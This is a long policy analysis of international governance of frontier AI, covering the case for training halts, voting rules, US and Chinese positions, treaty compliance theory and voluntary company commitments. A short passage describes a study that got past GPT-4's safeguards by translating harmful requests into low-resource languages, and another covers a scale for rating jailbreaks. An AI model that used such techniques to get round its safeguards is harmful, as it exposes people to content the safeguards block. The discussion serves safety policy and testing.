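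The calculation for a long, worldwide halt is easier to follow in lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, 120 million more people would die during a 20-year halt. Suppose also that the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, and that the halt would remove half the risk. The halt would then prevent more deaths than it causes, on average, if the chance of disaster without a halt is above 3%. The table shows how this threshold changes under different assumptions.

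| Chance of disaster | Share of risk the halt removes | Deaths AI would prevent each year | Expected lives saved by the halt | Lives lost to delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 6 million | 400 million | 120 million | Halt |
| 1% | Half | 6 million | 40 million | 120 million | Continue |
| 10% | A tenth | 6 million | 80 million | 120 million | Continue |
| 10% | Half | 30 million | 400 million | 600 million | Continue |
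| 25% | Half | 30 million | 1 billion | 600 million | Halt |

Experts' estimates of the chance of disaster differ so much that two sensible people could accept the formula and still disagree about the halt. Scher and colleagues cite Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% and Dario Amodei's of 10% to 25%, though both meant catastrophe and not necessarily extinction. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. All these figures are opinions rather than measurements.

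The example also leaves out future generations, whose interests would strongly favour a halt, and ordinary economic gains, which would favour continuing. Nor does it account for the possibility that a halt could increase the risk if it moved development into a secret and less careful project. Shorter halts are easier to justify. If five years removed a quarter of the risk, the halt would lead to 30 million more deaths and be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 1.5%. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but worry that it would not be enough.

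Neither treaty would make officials do this calculation for each model. A fixed compute limit avoids having to agree on a probability, but it also stops training runs that would have been harmless. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets the institutes decide what risk is unacceptable. They could choose a number, as the US nuclear regulator did when it set a goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. But nuclear engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable data for frontier models.

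### Abuse, error and possible safeguards

An official who can halt a model could use that power to punish a critic or help a competitor. The June order raised this suspicion. The government did not publish it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, so some people speculated that the government was targeting it.

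Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the secrecy made it hard to rule out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the lack of a reasoned and transparent process and called on Congress to legislate. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

One president would find it harder to misuse an international body if several governments had to agree to a halt, but the body could still serve the countries that control it. Under the superintelligence agreement, the United States and China would decide what everyone else may train. An earlier version, *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, had a conference of all members elect the council.

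Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists concentration and abuse of power among the risks of more centralised AI development. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a serious argument for some agreement, but it doesn't follow that two governments should run it.

The permission to attack data centres is the part most open to abuse. The attacking government would judge its own evidence, and if it was the United States or China, it would also sit on the council that reviewed the attack. Governments could drop this article and keep the rest, since they already have a right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

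Time limits would help with honest mistakes. Under the superintelligence agreement, the head of the Technical Body could tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The agreement sets no time limit on pausing a training run. A better rule would allow a short halt on weak evidence and require independent testers to confirm the danger before anyone could extend the halt. Anthropic said on the first day that other models could do what Amazon had reported, and an outside tester could probably have checked this within a week.

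The halted company should also be able to appeal. Neither proposal provides for this, and only states can use the superintelligence agreement's dispute process. The halt should stay in force during the appeal, because a company that published its model's weights while waiting could not take them back.

A narrow trigger would prevent many unnecessary halts. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would probably score very low on what it added. Requiring safeguards that nobody can break would be a much worse rule, since no developer can currently meet it, as *Commerce Eased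 Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues.

Companies shouldn't have the final say over a scale that determines when governments can stop them. A narrow trigger will miss dangers nobody thought to include, so the body would also need a general emergency power with a short time limit.

Halts can also deprive people of useful AI. The superintelligence agreement would reduce this loss by allowing exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would do so by pausing only models that fail their tests. Stopping a model before release also causes less disruption than withdrawing one that people already rely on, which favours licensing a release over halting it afterwards. Anthropic, for example, said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

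Many governments will object that a foreign body has no right to stop their companies. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty partly meets this objection by leaving enforcement to each state, although a government could then quietly let its own developer continue. But most countries have no frontier developer to protect, and a foreign government can already halt the systems their people use. In June, one American official's order cut off Fable's users in every country, and no other government had a say in it.

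## Membership, voting and the consent of the United States and China

Anthropic took two models offline within hours of Howard Lutnick's order because it is an American company and the US government could have punished it for refusing. An international body could issue the same order but would have to ask the US government to enforce it. Its formal powers therefore matter less than whether the countries that host frontier developers have accepted them.

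Most of those developers are in two countries. The 2026 Stanford AI Index counts 59 notable AI models from the United States and 35 from China, according to an opinion article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. A treaty that only one of them joined would hold back that country's companies but not the other's, so neither is likely to join first. If neither joined, the treaty could still restrict what its members buy, but its inspectors couldn't enter labs in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

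### The American objections

President Trump refuses international control of AI mainly because he thinks the United States is winning. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he also dismissed people who warn about AI as the same ones who warn about global warming.

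His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the Security Council a fuller argument the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This is a weak reason to leave AI to national governments, because most of them understand it no better. In IPS Journal, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, replies that states should first settle an AI body's tasks and then provide the expertise and money those tasks require.

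Kratsios's argument about democracy is better. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told other governments to do the same for their own people. Voters can remove members of Congress but not an international secretariat. Still, few parliaments can follow his advice. Kenya's parliament, for example, can restrict the use of an American model in Kenya, but it can't make the developer test it properly.

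David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objects on more practical grounds that China has already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise. AP's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He is partly right, because inspectors could count China's chips much more easily than they could show what it was using them for.

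Trump has sounded a little more flexible since September. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

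His condition about China leaves a small chance that he would accept a limit that demonstrably bound China too, but the limit would have to be narrow. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, has endorsed guardrails with China on subjects such as nuclear weapons while ruling out "a throttle on our innovators", according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. A limit on training runs is such a throttle. Kratsios's objection to a global regulator doesn't depend on China. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that he told the UN much the same in September 2025.

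### China's terms

China says it wants the UN to govern AI, but on terms that would make a halt order very hard to adopt. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that developing countries should have more say. He said AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game", in the translation quoted by dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. According to Xinhua, he wanted countries to coordinate their rules and standards until there was a global framework with broad consensus. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and condemned exclusive "small circles".

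Fu returned to the Council on 24 November and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). These complaints are almost certainly about American chip controls, and they suggest that China would want those controls relaxed in return for accepting inspections. The United States has kept chip controls out of its AI talks with China, so that bargain, the most obvious one, is not yet on offer.

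China's sponsorship of WAICO is consistent with Fu's speeches. It gives China a leading place among developing countries without exposing Chinese labs to inspection.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which is still open to other leaders. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. That contrast fairly describes what the two leaders say about risk, but China looks closer to the United States than to Finland on giving an international body power to act. So does Russia, whose representative told the Council that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should rest on consensus, Xinhua reports.

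### One halt order under different voting rules

Suppose evaluators find that an unreleased American model can shut down hospital networks without human help. An international body's staff propose ordering the US government to block the model's release for 90 days, and every member state except the United States votes for the order.

In the UN Security Council, a binding order to stop an American AI model would need nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from a permanent member. The United States could therefore block the order even if the other 14 members supported it. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain when it is a party to a dispute, but only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully, so the rule would not apply to a binding order. Procedural questions are not subject to the veto, and nine members could put the model on the agenda and hold a public meeting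 about it over American objections.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board has no vetoes, and most decisions need only a majority of those voting. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology always get seats, but each has only one vote. An order that only one member opposed would pass 34 to 1.

Votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) depend mainly on the size of each country's economy and its openness to trade. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and China about 6.1%. Some major decisions, such as changing members' financial quotas, need 85%. If an AI safety body used the same vote shares and threshold, an order against an American model would fail with 83.5% if only the United States objected. An order against a Chinese model would pass with 93.9% if only China objected.

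The working group that oversees the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention uses another rule, which IPS Journal recommends as a model. It approves its assessment of each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block the result alone, but it can with the support of one other member.

| Rule | American model, only the US objects | Chinese model, only China objects | Who can block |
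|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Fails, 14–1 | Fails, 14–1 | Any permanent member, or any seven members that withhold support |
| Atomic agency's board | Passes, 34–1 | Passes, 34–1 | 18 members, if all 35 vote |
| IMF's 85% threshold | Fails with 83.5% | Passes with 93.9% | The US alone, or any group with more than 15% |
| Consensus minus one | Passes | Passes | Any two members |

Many governments would rather abstain than offend the United States or China. On the atomic agency's board, abstentions don't count. When the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, 19 members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained. Russia and China voted against but could not block the decision. Some IMF decisions need 85% of all votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The five original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa)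 have just over 14% between them, so China could block an order if the other four and one more medium-sized country, such as Saudi Arabia, voted against it or abstained.

An AI body could weight votes by computing power instead of economic size, but this would make the imbalance much worse. The United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. If only those two countries voted, the United States would have about 94% of the votes and could meet an 85% threshold without China, which would almost certainly refuse to sign such a treaty.

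The atomic agency's rule is the only one of the four that would let the body stop an American or Chinese model over the objections of its home government and a few allies. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that rule for a body with power over American AI companies. It accepts the rule at the atomic agency partly because the agency has no authority over American nuclear weapons, and the United States chooses which of its civilian plants to offer for inspection. Trump has also taken the United States out of international arrangements he dislikes, including the Paris climate agreement and, as IPS Journal notes, a deal on a minimum corporate tax.

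A body with power to act would probably have to give both countries a veto, as the draft agreement on superintelligence does. One way to make it harder for a veto to block action is to reverse it, as the 2015 Iran deal did. A halt would take effect when independent testers confirmed a danger and would continue unless the members voted to lift it. But then either country could keep the other's model off the market indefinitely by vetoing the lifting of the halt. A time limit on each halt would make this much less dangerous, though even a few months is a long delay for a company racing its competitors.

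### A small club or every country

A small group can usually act faster. The first round of global tariff negotiations, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took about seven months, while the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994 involved 123 and took more than seven years. The Uruguay Round also covered much more, so the number of countries explains only part of the extra time. IPS Journal cites the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries created soon after the 1973 oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force, both of which began as small groups.

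These examples support forming a club of countries that already agree. The American version is Pax Silica, a group for securing the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that at the group's summit in June, the US official Jacob Helberg presented a separate declaration on AI opportunity and said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A club of allies could coordinate export controls or safety tests well, but it would do little to ease the fear that a rival will race ahead, because the rival would not be a member.

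Slowing a race requires an agreement among the rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main missile treaties bilaterally, without waiting for other countries. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents is a very modest version of this approach. Agreement is harder to reach between two governments that distrust each other than among friendly ones, but it would cover most of the companies that matter.

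Universal membership is fairer than a club, and it also leaves developers no country outside the treaty to move to. If a treaty limited training only in the United States and China, a developer could look for another country with cheap electricity and a friendly government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that this gap may be manageable, because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each kind of controlled nuclear equipment. A few supplier countries could therefore keep chips away from a haven, at least until better algorithms greatly reduced the number of chips that training needs.

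Many governments have joined more than one international AI initiative. HK01's *29國 vs 35國* (2026) lists WAICO's 29 founding members and the 35 countries, including the United States, that signed the American statement on AI opportunity. Of the 20 countries whose leaders signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, 13 had also signed the American statement, including Finland and Norway. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also among the 20, had joined WAICO, and Kazakhstan had signed the American statement as well. Signing any of these texts commits a government to little, so the lists are a poor guide to which governments would accept inspections.

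### One body or several

Membership also depends on the number of organisations, since a country might accept testing standards from one body but refuse to join another that could halt its companies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one central AI organisation with several, using the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes.

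A central organisation would have more political weight, and governments would have fewer separate negotiations to follow, which would help small countries most. It could also stop states from taking an issue to whichever forum suits them. In the 1980s, rich countries dissatisfied with the UN's intellectual property agency moved much of the subject into trade negotiations, where they had more leverage. But Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body may be slow and brittle, and may have to weaken its rules to attract members. They think a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than several separate bodies, but a badly designed one could be worse because it would be difficult to replace.

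They expected fragmentation to last for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to work together. Six years later, it is still unclear whether those bodies have. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes AI governance as advancing through like-minded coalitions, the narrow arrangement between the United States and China, and UN processes that might eventually bring the others together. No one has given the UN processes the authority to do that.

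Belfield proposes four linked institutions and a series of phases for each.

| Institution | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Risk assessments before frontier training runs | Regulators decide whether a model is safe enough to release |
| International AI Agency | First evaluations of frontier models | Trial audits and inspections of data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A registry of chips with unique identifiers | Use of the agreement to reinforce the agency's rules |
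| US-led partnership to train frontier models | Agreement on a pilot project | Agreements with adversaries |

The agency would monitor and harmonise national regulation, and only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. A government could likewise refuse to let a domestic developer accumulate chips unless it accepted oversight. Belfield thinks building all this could take years or decades.

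The phases are the best part of the plan. A chip registry would help enforce today's export controls even without the agency, and governments can test models together before they agree on inspections. Phasing also makes the plan less fragile than a single treaty that has to settle everything at once.

All four institutions use access to advanced chips as the reward for joining, and the United States has more control over that access than any other country. If an American government lost interest, all four would be weakened. The plan also assumed that the United States would build on a 2023 executive order requiring companies to report large training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

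Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by one company or one state. But China would be outside the partnership until the last phase, watching the United States and its allies combine their resources. That could easily speed up the Chinese programme that the final agreements are supposed to restrain, so talks with China would be more useful near the beginning.

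### States without frontier developers

Most of the UN's 193 members have no frontier developer, and their governments want a say in the rules. They have some reason to expect that they won't get one. Prothom Alo points out that a country must endorse AI principles to join the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, and that many countries had no chance to help write them. IPS Journal objects that the only speakers from the Global South at the Security Council's September meeting were representatives of Council members.

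Voting rules could exclude these countries just as effectively. South Africa has about 0.6% of the votes at the IMF. But giving each country one vote would let states with no AI industry outvote the ones that would bear most of the cost. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses a compromise. When its council can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of participating countries and of donors that gave 60% of the money. An AI body could require the support of 60% of its members and of members with 60% of the computing power. The United States would probably keep a veto, but poorer countries would have one too if they voted together.

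They also need access to testing, because a model that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which have relatively little text for training AI. By trying several of these languages, they got around GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a government in southern Africa shouldn't have to assume so. It could also contribute by helping to test models in its own languages, which few evaluators in California or London speak.

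The argument over benefits is harder to settle. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026) argues against what he describes as the UN's idea that every country needs an "irreducible minimum" of its own computers, data and models. He thinks countries that copy what already exists will stay a generation behind. He is right that training frontier models in 190 countries would be wasteful, but the order that cut off Fable's users worldwide in June is a strong argument against relying entirely on American models. Regional data centres and openly published models would be a cheaper safeguard, although publishing the most capable models would make a later halt impossible.

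China is offering help that governments can use now. Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026) mentions 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. That is only a thousand a year for the whole developing world, but a government can accept what both sides offer, because the American declaration does not require its signatories to accept new limits on AI.

A safety treaty would have to compete with those offers. The nuclear treaty promised states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections, and Belfield proposes that the International AI Agency likewise share benefits as well as monitor compliance. For AI, the benefits might include computing time for hospitals and universities, or early warnings about security flaws. In return, states without frontier developers can let inspectors into their data centres and refuse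 to host developers trying to avoid the treaty.

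## Whether a body limited to coordination would work

The United States and China have not agreed to let an international body inspect or halt their AI developers, but they are discussing how to warn each other about incidents and how to assess advanced models. A body limited to coordination is therefore the most likely kind to be created soon, though it would depend on others to act. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about whether coordination alone can be enough.

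### Why states break their promises

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. They reason that states negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, officials feel bound by law, and following a rule takes less work than repeatedly reassessing whether to follow it. They admit that nobody can prove this with statistics, but they adopt the assumption because it draws attention to practical ways of improving compliance rather than to sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

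In their view, most breaches aren't deliberate. A treaty's wording may be unclear, the government may lack the money or skills to comply, or the required changes may take time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help, so a fine would have achieved little.

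If this is right, a coordination-only body has most of the tools it needs. It can clarify rules, train regulators and publish who is falling behind. Clarifying rules would be especially useful for AI. In the 1980s, a legal unit in the US Defense Department checked tests of space-based missile defences against its own interpretation of a treaty with the Soviet Union, an interpretation kept secret from Soviet lawyers. An AI developer does much the same when it decides privately whether its test network counts as isolated.

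In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that governments generally comply with treaties but think this proves little. Governments can avoid breaches by signing only treaties that are easy to keep, much as a school orchestra can avoid mistakes by playing only easy pieces. The SALT II agreement of 1979, for example, allowed the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals to grow by 50% to 70%. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that the whale population crashed even though members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, because the quotas were too high.

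Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They argue that deeper treaties need larger punishments, and illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. If one cheats on an agreed cut, the other suspends cooperation. Two periods of suspension are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts get deeper.

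They also point to clearly deliberate breaches. The Washington Naval Treaty limited warships between the world wars, but Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced. Neither navy had misunderstood the limit or lacked the skill to build a smaller ship.

Nuclear arms control is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%, yet no outside body could punish violations of either. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements without enforcement exist, but suspect that these two were less deep than they look because the Soviet system was collapsing. Both treaties also let each side inspect the other, and withdraw if the other cheated. A body limited to coordination could not offer the inspections.

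### Two payoff tables

Each theory is right about a different kind of problem. Suppose the United States and China are choosing between two formats for reporting AI incidents. The numbers are how much each country benefits, with the American payoff first.

| | China uses format A | China uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses format A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **US uses format B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both countries use format A, either would lose 3 by switching alone, so neither needs inspectors or fines to keep it to the standard. A coordinating body is still useful, because they might otherwise choose different formats or get stuck with format B.

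Now suppose they have agreed to limit the size of training runs.

| | China keeps the limit | China breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by breaking the limit whatever China does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if China keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if China breaks it. China faces the same choice, so both break the limit and each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Writing the limit more clearly would not change either country's incentive to break it.

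A penalty could. Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Cheating adds g but costs p × F on average, so a government that weighs only these costs will comply if

$$p \times F > g$$

In the table, g is 2, so the penalty must exceed 4 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 20 if it is 10%.

The same condition applies to companies. Suppose a developer would lose $200 million to delays if it isolated its tests properly. If a regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed $800 million to deter cheating. Under a ceiling of 3% of turnover, like the EU's, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would be fined at most $600 million, so cheating would be profitable. If better inspection caught half of all violations, a fine just above $400 million would be enough, and the same ceiling would allow it.

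A well-chosen rule can also make cheating easier to detect. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report discharges of three to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. An inspector in port can easily see whether a ship has them, and compliance became almost perfect. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. A coordination-only AI body could write rules that are just as easy to check, such as requiring a physically disconnected test network, but somebody else would have to penalize violations.

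### When retaliation can replace a penalty

A government that cheats may also lose the other side's cooperation. Dai explains that much research since the mid-1980s has treated international institutions as sources of information that make this retaliation possible.

In the training example, suppose China cheats secretly for k years, after which the United States discovers this and abandons the limit for good. China then gets 5 a year until discovery and 1 a year afterwards, instead of a steady 3. If it values each year's payoff at a fraction d of the previous year's, cheating pays when

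$$5(1-d^k) + d^k > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad d^k < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A patient government, with d at 0.9, would gain from cheating only if it went undetected for seven years, while an impatient one, with d at 0.6, would need only two. Shared information can therefore support a real restriction between governments that care about the future, if someone detects cheating soon enough.

Retaliation works less well for AI, because it is useful only while the retaliating country can still catch up. If two years of secret training gave China a decisive lead, it might never face the years with a payoff of 1. A body that relied on governments' own reports would probably find out about the training too late.

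Scientific evidence might change the payoffs. If both governments became convinced that breaking the limit could produce an AI that neither could control, the payoff for breaking it alone might fall from 5 to 2. Each would then prefer to keep the limit as long as the other did. This is the most hopeful argument for a body that only gathers evidence and brings states together. But a government that kept the limit alone would still get 0, so each would want proof that the other was keeping it. A body limited to coordination can't send inspectors to check.

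### Which AI problems fit which table

Developers and governments often have different incentives, so the same rule can fit the second table for developers and be closer to the first for governments.

| Problem | Who gains by cheating | Whether coordination could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Common format for incident reports | Almost nobody | Yes |
| Common testing methods | Few, though companies may lobby for easy tests | Yes |
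| Isolating dangerous agents during tests | Developers | Yes, if national law requires isolation |
| Reporting embarrassing incidents | Developers, and sometimes governments | Partly |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Suppliers and their customers | Only if nearly every country takes part |
| Limits on training, or a slowdown | Developers and governments | Probably not |

Isolating agents takes developers time, but the US government has a good reason to require it whatever China does. The victims of an attack can be American, as Hugging Face was in July. If the US government made isolation compulsory, an international body would only have to supply a good standard. The US government has less reason to require isolation when the victim is abroad, as Australia was in the Medicare breach.

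Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still need to make it, and a supplier that screens DNA orders could refuse theirs. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that unregulated suppliers anywhere can become safe havens. It also argues that states may not need a new treaty, because the Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540 already provide a legal basis and need only clarification. Existing binding law could give a coordinating body's guidance some force, though the article says governments will probably struggle to agree even on the clarification.

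Limits on training are the hardest case because a government that hopes to win an AI race may want its leading developer to break them, and would have little reason to fine it.

### What studies of treaties have found

The largest statistical review of treaties gives some support to Downs and colleagues. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Only 82 of those studies had enough detail to be combined statistically. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

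Hoffman and colleagues found consistent benefits only from treaties on trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. In a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman add that enforcement was the only design feature linked to better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

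That sounds very bad for a coordination-only body. But there is little evidence for Hoffman's conclusion, in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, compared with two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore seems to rest on two environmental treaties.

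Governments also choose which treaties include enforcement. They may add penalties when they already intend to comply, in which case the treaty would have done well without them. According to Nautilus, trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, so the review gives less support to trade-linked penalties than Trager and colleagues suggest when they cite it.

The statistical method is also a weakness, because the reviewers had to compare studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture. They converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly a study detected an effect more than how large the effect was. A treaty with a large benefit could therefore look like a failure if there was little data on it.

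Another of the review's findings favours coordination. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the publicity and contact between officials during negotiations may matter more than the law that follows. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing their policies.

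Governments can also sign an agreement instead of acting on the problem. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments get diplomatic credit for signing and face few consequences afterwards. A government could similarly use an AI safety agreement to look responsible.

Voluntary codes are closer to what a coordination-only body would produce. The World Health Organization has one on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad, partly meant to stop rich countries from draining poorer ones of staff. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* looked at four rich countries four years after the WHO adopted it. Most of its informants reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, and the answers had been much the same after 11 months. This is what we would expect from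 the second table, since each country gains by recruiting while others hold back.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies that eventually signed had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

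The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, had the lowest, at 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

The pattern broadly matches the payoff tables. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, and every company had joined a forum for sharing information. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies that make audio or images averaged 84% on labelling AI-generated content, the best result for any commitment that applied to them. Many of them follow a common industry standard for labelling.

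These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it for security reasons. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish evidence, and some made little sense for companies that mainly use other developers' models. Wang and colleagues also can't tell how much the companies would have done without the commitments. But more than a year after most companies had made their promises, outsiders couldn't confirm that many of them had been kept, which is a serious failure for an arrangement that depends on reputation.

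At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks setting out when a model's risks would be intolerable. They agreed to do so by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and by spring 2025 METR had counted 12 with published frameworks, though that count doesn't show whether the companies follow them.

A dispute over the Seoul promises illustrates the problem of ambiguity. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published safety information only weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused Google of breaking its promise, while Google said it was meeting its commitments and had described the early version as experimental. A coordinating body could have prevented that argument by defining "release", but it could not have made Google publish on time.

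### The White House accord

The latest American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

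The one-page text sets out four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they break into computer systems, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should also check the monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

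Outside audits and independent board committees would be a real improvement on a company checking itself. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty.

The pact's wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official objects that the pact's signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that no government lawyer would accept either word. The pact uses "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices, so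 the companies firmly committed to coordinate but left the more demanding measures optional.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but critics want more, and the deterrence condition helps explain why. Auditors may raise the chance of detecting a violation, but the accord sets no penalty for one. The critic at Homeland Security News Wire notes that the accord also leaves the commercial incentive to keep testing new capabilities unchanged. Critics of the Paris Call have made a similar complaint.

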